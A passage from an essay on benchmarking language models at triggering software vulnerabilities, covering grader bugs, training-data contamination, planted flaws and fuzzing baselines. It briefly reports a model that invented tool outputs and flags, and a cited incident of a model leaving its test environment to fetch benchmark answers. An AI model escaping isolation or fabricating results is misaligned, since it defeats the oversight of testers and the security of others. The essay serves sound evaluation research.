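A fixed target also makes scores easier to compare. If any flaw counted, every model might trigger the same very easy flaw in a program, and several test items in that program would then measure the same thing. Open-ended grading also takes more work. Wang and colleagues had to examine the 35 remaining faults by hand before they knew they had nine zero-days.

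The AI Cyber Challenge's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) let a team score in the final with any input that reliably reproduced a crash, provided the problem was in the project's own code and not just in the harness. Additional inputs for the same flaw earned no extra points, so the organizers needed a method for deciding when two crashes had the same cause. They also reserved the right to review submissions after each round.

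Even with a fixed target, testers have to decide how narrowly to define it. Ding and Wu found 27 CyberGym items whose description also fits a second flaw that remains after the patch. The model never sees the original crash report, so triggering the second flaw satisfies the task as described. Ding and Wu recommend that a test state whether it requires one specific flaw or accepts any flaw that fits the description.

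Testers can also report the two kinds of result separately. Inspect, the UK government's open-source software for testing models, has its own version of CyberGym. Its documentation reports a May 2026 run in which GPT-4.1 scored 11.6% for reproducing the target and 3.1% for "New Vuln", meaning that the input also affected the patched version. The name is slightly too strong, because some of those inputs may have exposed incomplete patches rather than new flaws.

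Shi and colleagues avoid the problem by picking a branch, a point in the code where the program can take either of two paths, and asking for an input that makes it take a particular one. Their fuzzer has already found such an input, so they know the task is possible. The grader can tell with certainty whether a model hit the right target by checking which path the program took, and a model gets partial credit for reaching the right function. But taking a branch breaks no memory rule, so these tasks measure a model's ability to reach code rather than its ability to trigger a flaw.

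In a separate part of SWE-Test, models explore a program for 12 hours without a fixed target. The score depends on how much new code their inputs run. The researchers list the 13 confirmed bugs separately and don't count them toward the score.

### When a correct input fails

A grader can also reject a correct input because of how it runs the program or reads the report. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a review of the competition by Zhang, Park and colleagues, describes several cases from the final. The mistakes were in the checks competitors used to decide what to submit, but a test's grader could easily contain the same ones.

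One flaw in systemd, which starts and manages services on many Linux computers, caused a crash only when the program processed the input a second time. The organizers ran each input 100 times by default. Some competing systems ran the input only once, detected no crash and discarded a correct answer.

The patched version also needs repeated runs. If a flaw causes a crash only some of the time, one clean run is weak evidence that the patch works. SEC-bench Pro's software makes up to three attempts on each version and accepts a clean result only if every attempt was clean.

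Another flaw, in the video decoder dav1d, was an arithmetic overflow, so the teams needed UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer instead of AddressSanitizer. Several teams had included UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, but only one team's system handled the flaw correctly. A test that used only AddressSanitizer would mark every model as failing on such a flaw.

The third case was in shadowsocks, a program for getting around internet censorship. One long function in the program had five separate overflows. Their reports differed only in line number, so systems that grouped crashes by function treated the five flaws as one.

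In a fixed-target test, the same shortcut could give a model credit for triggering the wrong one of the five. Ding and Wu's automatic comparison also ignores line numbers, because they shift between versions of a program. This comparison decided 782 of GLM-5.3's passes, so the true number of inputs that hit a different flaw could be somewhat higher than 89.

### Mistakes in the grader

Sometimes the grading software itself has a bug. According to a change log entry dated 3 April 2026, Inspect's version of CyberGym had been testing the wrong input. The documentation lists all results from earlier versions as invalid.

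GPT-4.1's later score of 11.6% is close to the 9.4% that Wang and colleagues reported for the same model. This suggests the repaired grader works, though the setups differ in other ways. For example, Inspect's version gives the model no internet access, so it can't install extra tools.

Testers can catch many such bugs by giving the grader inputs whose correct verdict they already know. The original triggering input should pass, while a harmless input and one that triggers a different flaw should both fail. *From Runnable to Verifiable* reports running control inputs in 19 cases, and in seven of them the controls revealed that the check for success gave false positives.

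### The practical ceiling

If some items reject correct answers, a model can trigger every target and still lose points, so the highest score achievable in practice is below 100%.

To see how many CyberGym items might have such problems, Ding and Wu compared each item's description, patch and program versions with the original crash report. They found an inconsistency in 338 of the 1,507 items, or 22.4%.

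| Problem | Items | GLM-5.3's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| The patched version still contains a flaw that fits the description | 205 | 71.7% |
| The description and patch are both about a different flaw | 110 | 63.6% |
| Only the description is misleading | 14 | 64.3% |
| Only the patch is wrong | 9 | 88.9% |
| No inconsistency found | 1,169 | 90.0% |

Most of the labels come from a language model that examined every item twice. Experts settled the 107 items on which its two answers disagreed. In a blind check of 90 of the other items, reviewers changed two labels, so the overall results are probably sound even if some labels are wrong.

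GLM-5.3 passed 234 of the 338 items, so the highest possible score is above 77.6%. An item with an incomplete patch usually still accepts some correct inputs, just as the shop item accepts Bartholomew. But a model that submits Wilhelmina can't know to try a longer name, because CyberGym never shows it the results from the patched version, so whether it gets credit is partly luck.

If GLM-5.3 had passed the inconsistent items at the same rate as the others, its score would have been about 90% instead of 85.3%. This is only a rough estimate of how much the inconsistencies lowered the score, because those items may also be harder for other reasons.

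Faulty test items can also raise a model's score. On items whose description and patch were about a different flaw from the one in the original crash report, 28 of GLM-5.3's 70 passes came from inputs that did not trigger the reported flaw. Some of those inputs may have been reasonable answers to the wrong description.

*Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, describes a "noisy practical ceiling" and argues that the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning for the test more than real ability. The company is building its own tests, so it has some interest in declaring this one finished. But the audit supports its point about small differences. Inputs that hit a different flaw accounted for 5.9 percentage points of GLM-5.3's score, more than the gap between 90% and 95%.

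Testers can raise the highest possible score by repairing or removing faulty items. Vals AI, a company that tests models on vulnerabilities newer than CyberGym's, applies the before-and-after rule only "when the differential oracle is valid", meaning when the comparison between the two versions works for that item. Each item matters much more in a small test such as the Nginx one, where one faulty item among the 14 would lower every model's highest possible score by seven percentage points. However, testers can check all 14 with the organizers' triggering inputs before they run a model.

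## Has the model seen the vulnerability before?

Even a perfect grader can't show whether a model worked out its input or remembered it. Developers train language models on large amounts of internet text, including source code, bug reports and patches, and they rarely publish a full list of what they used. *AgentXploit* (2026), which tests AI agents for security flaws, runs on a company's hosted model. It doesn't claim that its security evaluation is free of contamination, because nobody outside the company can check what was in the model's training data.

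*Contamination* means that a model has been exposed to the test items or their answers, in training or during the test. Some degrees of contamination matter much more than others.

### What a model may have met

Suppose the label shop is a popular open-source program, and the testers created the flaw by removing a length check from `make_label`.

Almost any model would have seen the program's ordinary source code in training. It would have learned that lines beginning with "gift" go to `make_label`, so it would need to read less code and could more easily write an input the program accepts. This probably raises scores on every famous program, including Nginx. The advantage is largely fair, since a human expert on the shop program would have it too.

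A model might also know an older flaw that resembles the new one. *SoK*, the review of the AI Cyber Challenge, reports that the organizers wrote most of the flaws for the final by hand to avoid contamination, but based them loosely on historical vulnerabilities. A model that knows the older flaw may recognize the pattern, though it still has to write an input for a different program. Security experts also learn from old flaws, so no sharp line separates useful knowledge from contamination. A close copy of an old flaw in the same file would be a much bigger problem.

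If the model has read about the flaw, with its patch and an explanation, it no longer has to find the flaw. It knows that a ten-letter name overflows the block and only has to write an input that gets such a name there. This helps most in a test like CyberGym, where the model has a whole codebase to search, and less in the Nginx test, where the prompt already contains the right file and the name of the fault.

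Half-remembered flaws can also mislead a model. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) gave four models 64 functions from public C code, each in a vulnerable and a patched version, and asked whether the code contained a use after free. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as a known vulnerability or fix, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong. In one case it called both versions of a Linux function vulnerable and cited a known flaw as support. Two OpenAI models almost never cited outside knowledge and were about as accurate overall. A model can use its memory without mentioning it, so these percentages don't measure how much the models remembered.

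Memorization undermines the test most when the model remembers the triggering input, because it can then pass by copying. The likelihood of this depends partly on the input's length. Wang and colleagues report that the original triggering inputs in CyberGym range from a few bytes to over a megabyte, and about two thirds are longer than 100 bytes. A model is unlikely to recall a large image file byte for byte, but a short web request is much easier to remember. The Nginx items are therefore more exposed to this kind of copying than most of CyberGym.

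Finally, a model may be able to look up the answer during the test, for example on the internet, even if it never saw the answer in training. Choosing new vulnerabilities helps only until someone publishes the answers.

### Spotting the line that doesn't belong

A model that has memorized the original Nginx code could have an advantage even if its training data contained none of the planted flaws, because the lines that the organizers changed may be easier to spot. In the shop example, a model that has memorized the original `make_label`, which stopped after nine letters, might detect that the test copy doesn't.

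Some evidence suggests that knowing what has changed is useful. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, 32 of the 48 scored projects came with a recent code change, and the competing systems had to look for flaws in that change. *SoK* reports that the competitors triggered 22 flaws that ordinary fuzzing had missed. Of these, 15 were in the projects with a code change, although those projects contained fewer than half of all the flaws. *SoK* attributes this mainly to language models reasoning about the changed code.

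A model's memory of Nginx is a much poorer guide than an exact list of changes. Nginx also differs from one version to the next, so the model would notice many harmless differences too. I suspect the advantage is real but modest, though Ristea and Mavroudis did not measure it. Testers could measure it by adding harmless changes of a similar size to the same files. If scores fell, the models had probably been using the oddness of the planted code as a clue.

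Historical vulnerabilities have a similar problem. Once developers fix a flaw, every later version contains the fix, so a model may know the repaired code better than the flawed code. The typical patch in CyberGym changes one file and seven lines. A model that remembers the current version could notice that the flawed version lacks a check without having read the bug report.

### When did the Nginx flaws become public?

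The project's release date rules out pre-training on its data only for models whose training data ended before that date. Later models could have seen the answers because the release made them available. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore claim too much when they write that the project's recent release "ensures that models could not have been pre-trained on this data".

The organizers published the project and its answers after the semifinal in August 2024. Ristea and colleagues published their first results the same year, so the release came between August and December 2024. The results table in the later paper lists version dates for most of the models. A model's training data normally ends months before its version date, because training and testing take time.

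| Models | Version date | Could the released answers be in the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (two versions), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | May to early August 2024 | No |
| o1-preview, o1-mini | September 2024 | Almost certainly not |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | Autumn 2024 | Very unlikely |
| o1, o3-mini, GPT-4.5 | December 2024 to February 2025 | Probably not |
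| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Not given | Unclear |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Possibly |

The "probably not" for OpenAI's later models is an indirect inference from CyberGym. Wang and colleagues count 142 flaws that became public after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff but only 139 more recent than July 2024, so the cutoff must be in July 2024 or earlier, before the semifinal. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, later than any of its models in the Nginx test, and those older models are unlikely to have newer training data than GPT-4.1's.

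Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the exception. *SoK* gives its training cutoff as October 2024 and describes the model as free of contamination, but that description refers to the flaws from the August 2025 final. The Nginx flaws come from the semifinal, about two months before the cutoff, so the model may have trained on the answers if the organizers released them quickly.

The results show little sign that Claude 3.7 Sonnet learned much from the published solutions. It did no better than o3-mini, and it missed one flaw only because its requests were too short, even though the published solution contains an input that works. o1-preview scored highest, and it almost certainly had no chance to learn the answers. So the claim that the flaws were unseen holds for nearly all the models, and contamination doesn't explain the ranking well.

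The situation is very different for 2026 models, which may have trained on the questions, the answers and a discussion of common mistakes. The answers have been online for about two years. The test's code is also public, and the paper prints one of the released triggering inputs beside a model's failed attempt.

A perfect score from a 2026 model could reflect memorization or the much greater capability of today's models, so it can no longer be used as evidence about unseen flaws. A poor score would still be informative, because the model would have failed despite a possible advantage. The set also remains useful for comparing two scaffolds around the same model. *AgentXploit* does this in its main comparison, where both systems have access to whatever the model has memorized, although one may make better use of it.

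### Comparing flaws from before and after the cutoff

The vulnerabilities in CyberGym became public between January 2017 and April 2025, so many were old enough to be in the models' training data. To test whether this affected the results, Wang and colleagues compared each model's success rates on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after its knowledge cutoff. If having seen the older vulnerabilities in training had helped a lot, the models should have done worse on the newer ones.

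| Model | Success before the cutoff | Success after the cutoff | p-value (Fisher's exact test) | p-value (two-proportion Z-test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | 0.77 | 0.77 |

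Three of the four models did slightly better on the newer flaws, while GPT-4.1 did worse. GPT-4.1's gap is not statistically significant by the usual standard. If its true success rate were the same for both groups, the probability of a gap at least this large (the p-value) would be between 11% and 13%, and researchers usually require less than 5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination had a limited impact.

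I think this is good evidence that memory does not explain most of the models' successes. It is much weaker evidence that memory had no effect, because the newer groups are small and the models seldom succeeded on either group.

At its success rate on the older flaws, GPT-4.1 would have triggered about 14 of the 142 newer ones. It triggered eight, but the difference would have counted as significant only if it had triggered six or fewer. Its success rate could therefore have fallen by half without the test detecting it. For o4-mini, the difference would not have been significant on either test even if the model had triggered none of the newer flaws.

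If GPT-4.1's true success rate on flaws it hadn't seen was 5.6%, and the older flaws were no easier, it would have triggered about 77 of the older flaws without help from memory. The other 56 successes would be due to contamination. The data fit this explanation reasonably well, but they also fit the explanation that contamination had no effect and the gap came from a little bad luck on the newer flaws.

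More items would reduce the role of luck, but newer flaws might still be harder or easier than old ones. Fuzzers tend to find the easy flaws in a program early, so a flaw that turns up after years of fuzzing may be unusually well hidden. But newly added projects and newly written code may add more easy ones. If the newer flaws were harder, scores would fall even without contamination. If they were easier, this could hide a real benefit from memory on the older flaws.

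Wang and colleagues dated each vulnerability by when it became public, but an open-source patch is often visible before the bug report. The training data may therefore include patches for some vulnerabilities in the newer group.

Comparing models with different cutoffs would help with the difficulty problem. According to the table, 54 flaws became public after GPT-4.1's cutoff but before Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Because both models would be working on the same flaws, an unusually large lead for Claude on those 54 would suggest contamination. But with so few flaws and such low success rates, only a huge effect would be visible.

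Results from a harder version of CyberGym also suggest that memory doesn't explain the model's successes. In this version, the model receives the code but no description of the flaw, so remembering the bug report should be especially useful. GPT-4.1 triggered 3.5% of all the flaws, and five of the 142 that were newer than its cutoff, which is also 3.5%. Five successes are very few, but they must have come from something other than memory of the reports.

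Wang and colleagues also argue that the low scores suggest the models weren't reciting answers. That was reasonable when the best model in the table triggered about one flaw in eight. The argument doesn't apply to GLM-5.3, which passed 85.3% of the items in 2026. If a model's cutoff is later than April 2025, the test has no flaws newer than the cutoff, so testers can't repeat the comparison without adding newer ones.

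### What happens on other security tests

Studies of *capture the flag* hacking competitions give mixed results. In these contests, a solver breaks into a prepared system or decodes a file to find a hidden piece of text, the flag.

*CTFusion* (2026) compares models' results in live competitions with their results on NYU CTF Bench, a fixed collection of challenges from 2017 to 2023. Most combinations of model and scaffold succeeded more than twice as often on the old challenges, many of which have public solutions. Ratings from the website CTFtime suggest that the two sets are about equally hard, but *CTFusion* doesn't attribute the gap to contamination alone, because the difficulty of individual challenges is very hard to measure.

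*AICrypto* (2025) found no such advantage. It compares 85 cryptography challenges that have official solutions online with 65 that don't. The models tended to do worse on the ones with solutions, perhaps because organizers are more likely to publish solutions to hard challenges. Some of the other 65 may also have unofficial solutions online, which would make the two groups more alike.

Neither result transfers directly to C vulnerabilities. A flag is usually one short string that is always correct, so a model can pass by reciting it, whereas a model that remembers a C flaw still needs an input that triggers it in the version and harness the testers use.

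### Catching a model in the act of remembering

Another often-repeated figure also comes from hacking competitions. The 2024 paper on EnIGMA, an agent that Abramovich and colleagues built for such contests, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked solutions at a rate of 14.1% on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 challenges from a contest for high-school students. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the figure, and Shi and colleagues cite it from there as about 14% for a leading model.

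EnIGMA reports that the model sometimes wrote an entire imaginary session in one reply, writing commands and making up the computer's responses until it had "found" a flag, without running anything. The paper calls this soliloquizing, and it affected 38.4% of the model's runs on InterCode-CTF. When such a reply contains the real flag, the model can't have got it from the challenge environment. Peng and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's age may explain the leaks, since older material is more likely to be in the training data. They also describe soliloquizing as unreliable behavior that appears when a model struggles with a hard task. The 14.1% is a result for one model on one old benchmark, so I wouldn't use it as an estimate for CyberGym or Nginx.

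Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, tested more directly whether their agent had memorized answers. It had solved 95% of the InterCode-CTF tasks they used, far more than earlier agents, and they suspected contamination. So they told the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks. It still submitted the correct flag for nine of the 85 tasks.

Even this is hard to interpret. The agent solved seven of the nine tasks within two turns, which Turtayev and colleagues take as a sign that those tasks were simple. Two of the seven are duplicates of each other. The most suspicious event came on another task, when the agent visited a web address belonging to a different task and found that task's flag, which was the wrong answer. The researchers concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark, but that they couldn't prove it.

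Testers could adapt this idea to sanitizer tests by telling the model which project and flaw they mean, withholding the code, and running whatever input it produces. If that input triggered an intricate flaw, it would be strong evidence of memory. Failure would be weaker evidence against memory, because a model may remember roughly what was wrong without remembering the input.

Another option is to check the records of successful runs for signs of recited answers. *CyberEvolver* (2026) describes a search for runs in which an agent submitted a flag before doing any real work, or submitted one that nothing in its earlier observations supported. The agents had generally inspected the target, run tools and revised their attempts first. This check is sensible, but it can miss a model that remembers the nature of a flaw and then spends an hour building the input. It also suits the Nginx test poorly,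 because the model has the relevant code in its first prompt and may succeed immediately just by reading it well.

Statistical methods try to detect whether an item was in a model's training data from the way the model handles it, even if the model doesn't recite it. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026) tests one such method on StarCoder, a code-writing model, using 108 programming problems known to have been in its training data. The method found 65% to 69% of them, but about four in ten of the problems it flagged were not known to be in the training data. Some of those may have been there without anyone having discovered it. At that level of accuracy, testers might learn something about a large collection, but they couldn't determine whether the model had seen a particular Nginx flaw.

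### Renaming the code

A model may recognize a program by its function and variable names, so testers can change them without changing how the program behaves. For example, `make_label` can become `function1`, and `name` can become `var1`.

In *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, Jin, Fu and Li (2025) compared original and renamed versions of five exercises from SEED Labs, a public collection used to teach software security. They removed the guiding comments from both versions and asked five models to write exploits. All the models made more mistakes on the renamed programs. Some may have solved two of the original exercises, but none solved any of the renamed ones. The small model Dolphin Mistral did best on the originals but much worse on the renamed versions, and the researchers suspect that it had trained on the course material.

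Jin and colleagues point out another explanation, which is that a name like `function1` doesn't show what the code is for. A human programmer who had never seen the exercises would probably also do worse with the renamed versions. Five exercises are too few to separate the two effects.

Testers could check whether renaming hurts performance through lost meaning or by disrupting the model's memory of the code by repeating the test on programs written after the models' training cutoff. If renaming hurt just as much on these programs, lost meaning would be the likely cause. If it hurt only on the older programs, memory would be the better explanation. Testers could also keep the code readable by replacing the names with different but equally helpful ones, such as `write_tag` for `make_label`.

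Some names have to stay because changing them would change which inputs work, as with the word "gift" if the harness looks for it. Nginx has many such words because web and mail protocols require them, and they would let most models guess what kind of program they were reading. *AgentXploit* goes further than Jin and colleagues by removing comments and original file paths as well as names. Even then, a model can remember the general pattern of a vulnerability, as Peng and colleagues observe of anonymized targets.

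### New flaws and private ones

The cleanest solution is to test models on unpublished flaws. The Nginx flaws were unpublished during the semifinal, so the competing systems were less likely to have seen them than any model tested on HonestCyberEval since.

Newly written and recently discovered flaws both become more likely to appear in models' training data over time. Choosing items from after the cutoff therefore "only delays the problem", as Shi and colleagues object, but a delay can be enough if the testers keep adding items, as Vals AI does with vulnerabilities newer than CyberGym's. Because the test then keeps changing, scores from March and November may not be comparable.

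Test challenges stay out of training data longer if they are kept private. Peng and colleagues describe how the security company XBOW paid outside specialists to write 104 original challenges and kept them confidential until release. The files contain *canary strings*, unique pieces of text that let AI developers find the files and remove them from training data. If a model can complete a canary string, it has almost certainly trained on a file that contains it. But canary strings only help keep a challenge out of training data if developers look for them, and people who discuss the challenge elsewhere usually won't copy the string.

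Keeping the test private also has drawbacks. Outsiders found the faulty items in CyberGym because the items were public, and a private test could contain just as many mistakes without anyone noticing. Testers who use a company's hosted model must also send it their private items, so they need some assurance that the company won't train on them. A reasonable compromise is to publish part of the set, so that others can check the design, and keep a similar part private. If a model does much better on the public part, contamination is a likely reason, provided the testers assigned items to the two parts at random. Random assignment should also make the two parts equally hard, which avoids the main weakness of a split by date.

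### Answers within reach during the test

None of these controls helps if the model can look up a published answer while it works. For a historical vulnerability, the bug report and the patch are usually easy to find online. The project's own files can also contain the answer, because developers who fix a flaw often add the triggering input to the project's test files to catch the flaw if it returns. A copy of the program from before the patch, like the one CyberGym provides, normally lacks that input, as long as the testers also remove later commits from the project's history.

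Existing files can also help legitimately. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to trigger a flaw in the code for an uncommon image format, and did so by altering a sample image from the project's files until the program failed. Testers need to decide beforehand which materials a model may use, because they won't be able to tell from the records of a run whether a discovery was clever or unfair.

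Inspect's version of CyberGym cuts off internet access so that the model can't look up the answer. Testers then have to install in advance every tool the model may need, or they may mistake a missing program for a lack of ability. SWE-Test allows network access, but its tasks are to find inputs that reach particular branches, and no public answers exist for these.

*OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, July 2026) reports on statements by OpenAI and Hugging Face about an OpenAI model that left its test environment to get a benchmark's answers. Testers of capable models therefore need to check that the isolation works, and to treat a success as invalid if the records show that the model got the answer elsewhere.

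HonestCyberEval is fairly safe in this respect, because the model has no browser or command line with which to look for the published solutions.

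## Which programs and vulnerabilities should the test use?

The surest way to test a model on a flaw that isn't in its training data is to write a new one. But a flaw written by a tester may be much easier to trigger than one a programmer leaves by accident, or hard in ways that real flaws seldom are. Flaws from old bug reports are natural, but the reports may be in the model's training data. Test designers have tried several ways to get flaws that are both realistic and unseen, and their choice affects what a score means.

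### Small programs written by a script

A script can produce new test items with little effort by writing short programs that each contain a flaw. Meta did this for part of *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), a collection of security tests for language models. The script varied the details at random, and the model had to find an input that made the program fail or produce a particular result. Meta could generate as many programs as it liked, and no model could have memorized the answers for newly written ones.

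Models did badly at first. Glazunov and Brand of Google then showed in *Project Naptime* (2024) that much of the difficulty came from the setup. When they gave the models a debugger, a code browser and a way to run Python scripts, the best score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer-overflow programs and from 0.24 to 0.76 on a harder group of memory errors. Since a mid-2024 model could already get full marks on the buffer-overflow programs, they are no use for telling today's models apart.

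The main weakness of these programs is that they contain so little code to read, and making the flaws harder would not fix that. The label-shop function is roughly the same size. It has one flaw, and the input goes into the function almost directly. By contrast, Wang and colleagues describe codebases in CyberGym with thousands of files and millions of lines.

A small program can still show that a model lacks the basics, since a model that can't overflow a ten-byte block in plain view is unlikely to trigger a vulnerability in Nginx. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) makes a similar argument for HonestCyberEval. Showing a model the flawed code is unrealistic, but if the model fails even with that help, the testers learn something useful using few resources.

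### Planting flaws in real software

Planting a flaw in an existing program keeps the size and messiness of real software. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) did this, although its organizers seem to have first considered reusing old flaws. Their draft rules from December 2023 came with a sample task that put a 2021 flaw back into the Linux kernel.

Trail of Bits, a security company that was building an entry, objected in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) that published flaws were almost certainly in the training data of commercial models, especially if someone had explained them in a blog post. It argued that systems built on those models would therefore do well in the competition but struggle outside it. The company also wanted DARPA to keep at least 65% of the projects secret before each stage, so that teams couldn't tailor their systems to particular programs.

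The later rules partly achieved this. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) committed the organizers to basing fewer than a third of the planted flaws on earlier ones. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the teams were not to learn any project's name before the round began.

The semifinal rules also explain why the organizers rewrote Nginx's commit history, the record of every change to the program. If they had added their flaws on top of the public history, a competing system could have found them by looking at the newest changes. Instead, they replaced the history with one very large first commit, followed by smaller commits that they had written or rearranged themselves. The smaller commits included harmless changes as well as flaws, and none had more than one planted flaw. Only the smaller commits counted,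 which gave the systems less code to search.

A team could still compare the copy with the public version of Nginx. The draft rules banned such comparisons, but DARPA dropped the ban. It expected the changes to the code and history to make many comparisons less useful, and it accepted that comparing versions is a normal way to analyze software.

None of this matters much in HonestCyberEval, because the model is never given the history. The harmless changes may still make the flaws a little harder to recognize from memory.

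According to *SoK*, the review of the competition, the organizers prepared 48 scored challenges from 24 projects for the final. The challenges contained 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Most were handwritten and modeled on past flaws, but a few were genuine flaws found during the preparations. The projects ranged in size from libexif, a 16,000-line library that reads the information cameras store in photographs, to Wireshark, a network analyzer with 4.9 million lines that contained 12 of the 40 C vulnerabilities.

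In 16 of the challenges, the systems had to search a whole codebase. In the 32 that came with a recent code change, the flaw didn't have to be in the changed lines. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that repaired flaws in the final, explains that a change might only switch on a feature that contained an older flaw.

Eight of the 32 changes contained no planted flaw. The organizers included them to see whether the systems would find previously unknown flaws. Harmless changes also make a test more realistic, since most changes to real software are harmless. But the changes with a planted flaw were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, while the other eight ranged from about 3,200 lines to over a million. A system given this pattern could have told the two groups apart without reading any code.

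### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

DARPA's rules called for flaws that mimic real ones. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the download tool curl, looked up the six flaws that the organizers had planted in his program. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), he describes three very similar null-pointer flaws in code for made-up network protocols, one of them named "totallyfineprotocl". Another flaw was in new code that copied part of a web server's reply into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length. Stenberg thought the flaws were rather straightforward and suspected many current tools could find them.

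He was judging how easy they are to notice in the source code, not how easy they are to trigger. Two of curl's six flaws were the only C flaws in the final that were triggered neither by the competitors nor by the researchers who later ran a fuzzer on them. *SoK* explains that the input had to go through several steps of encryption or encoding, and the language models made mistakes in those steps. So a planted flaw can look crude and still be hard to trigger, because the main difficulty may be getting the input to reach it.

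However, a model may recognize a crude planted flaw because it looks out of place. Nobody at the curl project would have written a handler for a protocol with that name. In the comments on *AIxCC curl details*, Stenberg suggests starting from a past flaw and changing it enough that it isn't identical. The test would then use a mistake that a programmer really made, without the exact answer being in the training data.

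Researchers who evaluate fuzzers have worried about planted flaws for much longer. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 fuzzing papers in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* and found no agreement on which programs to use. Some papers used LAVA-M, a set of four small Unix programs in which a tool called LAVA had planted flaws. Such a set is useful because researchers know every planted flaw and can count how many a fuzzer finds, but Klees and colleagues questioned whether those flaws were representative of natural ones.

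A typical LAVA flaw causes a fault only if four particular bytes of the input have a particular value. In the label shop, the equivalent would be a label that overflows only if the customer's name contains the letters "qzvx" in the right place. A fuzzer that tries random values has about one chance in 4.3 billion of matching the four bytes on each try. But the value appears in the source code, so a language model that reads the code can easily copy it. A test full of these flaws would make models look far better than they are.

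Some of the flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) are similar. *SoK* mentions backdoors that carried a "flag" string, as in a hacking competition. The organizers' notes on the systemd challenge, published as AIxCC's *Littoral Bonsai*, describe one of its flaws as a "poorly obfuscated backdoor". The same challenge also contains two flaws copied from old OSS-Fuzz reports, so a single project can contain very different kinds of flaws.

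Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) directly compared planted and natural flaws in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs, using more than 80 years of computing time in total. The fuzzers found many of the planted flaws but none of the 50 known natural ones. A likely reason is that the planted flaws tended to be closer to the paths that fuzzers take most often. Newer tools had made planted flaws harder to find, but they were still much easier to find than natural ones.

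This is strong evidence about flaws that software plants automatically, but weaker evidence about the Nginx flaws, because human experts can choose less obvious places to plant them. Natural flaws in a well-known program should also be hard to find, because people have already found and fixed the easy ones. A planted flaw is more like a mistake in newly added code. Planted flaws may therefore suit a test of how well a model checks new code, but they are probably too easy for a test of whether it can find what years of fuzzing have missed.

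### What could an ordinary fuzzer have found?

For *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the flaws from the final, using only harnesses that they knew could reach a flaw. Each run used 16 processor cores and stopped after six hours per harness, or earlier if the fuzzer had found all the planted flaws there. They did this three times and counted a flaw as found if any run triggered it.

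| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the final | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Triggered by the fuzzer | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Missed by the fuzzer, triggered by a competitor | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Triggered by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The fuzzer triggered three quarters of the C flaws without understanding any code. It did much worse in Java, where the inputs often had to follow complicated rules and many flaws made the program hang or run out of memory instead of crashing.

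*SoK* reports that the organizers deliberately made the C flaws in Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks mostly easy for a fuzzer to find, because they wanted to test other skills. In its notes on systemd, AIxCC calls all four flaws there "trivially fuzzable". The hard part was recognizing when several crashes had the same cause, and repairing that cause properly. AIxCC's notes on shadowsocks, *rabbit fix*, say that challenge was meant to test whether the systems could patch all the flaws.

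Those three projects contained 21 of the 40 C flaws. Even if the fuzzer triggered all 21, it must have triggered at least nine of the other 19, so the deliberately easy flaws explain only part of the result. Not every flaw in the three projects was easy, either. According to AIxCC's *brown eyebrow*, the organizers designed one Wireshark challenge to be easy to identify but hard to trigger, and only one team scored with a triggering input.

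The 22 flaws that only competitors triggered give a better idea of what language models add. Six of the seven teams each triggered between seven and 16 flaws that the fuzzer had missed. Some of these flaws required an input with a strict structure. For example, one curl harness expected a series of records, each made up of a type, a length and the contents, in that order. A fuzzer that changes bytes at random will usually make the length wrong, but a model can read the rules in the source code and write a valid record. In other cases, the code chose which function to call at run time, and the models still worked out how to reach the flaw. *SoK* attributes most of this advantage to the language models, partly because three teams that used little besides ordinary fuzzing and models all triggered flaws that fuzzing alone had missed.

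Suppose a model triggered 30 of the 40 C flaws. Readers would need the fuzzing results to judge that 75% score, because it matters which 30 they were. If they were the same 30 the fuzzer found, the model would have added nothing to a free tool that has existed for years. If they included the eight that only competitors had triggered, the result would be much more interesting. Only the ten flaws the fuzzer missed can show that a model outperforms it.

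Ristea and Mavroudis report no fuzzing baseline for the 14 Nginx flaws, so readers can't make this comparison. Some of the flaws need little more than an overlong value in the right place, which fuzzers are good at producing. Others depend on an unusual option or command that a fuzzer might never try. The published scores don't show how many flaws belong to each group.

Even without a fuzzing baseline, a model's success is fair evidence that it understood the code. A fuzzer may try millions of inputs in an hour, while a model in the Nginx test gets at most 15 attempts, too few to succeed by brute force. But Ristea and Mavroudis also present the test as a measure of risk, and the baseline matters there because an attacker who could quickly trigger the same flaw with a fuzzer gains much less from a model than one who couldn't.

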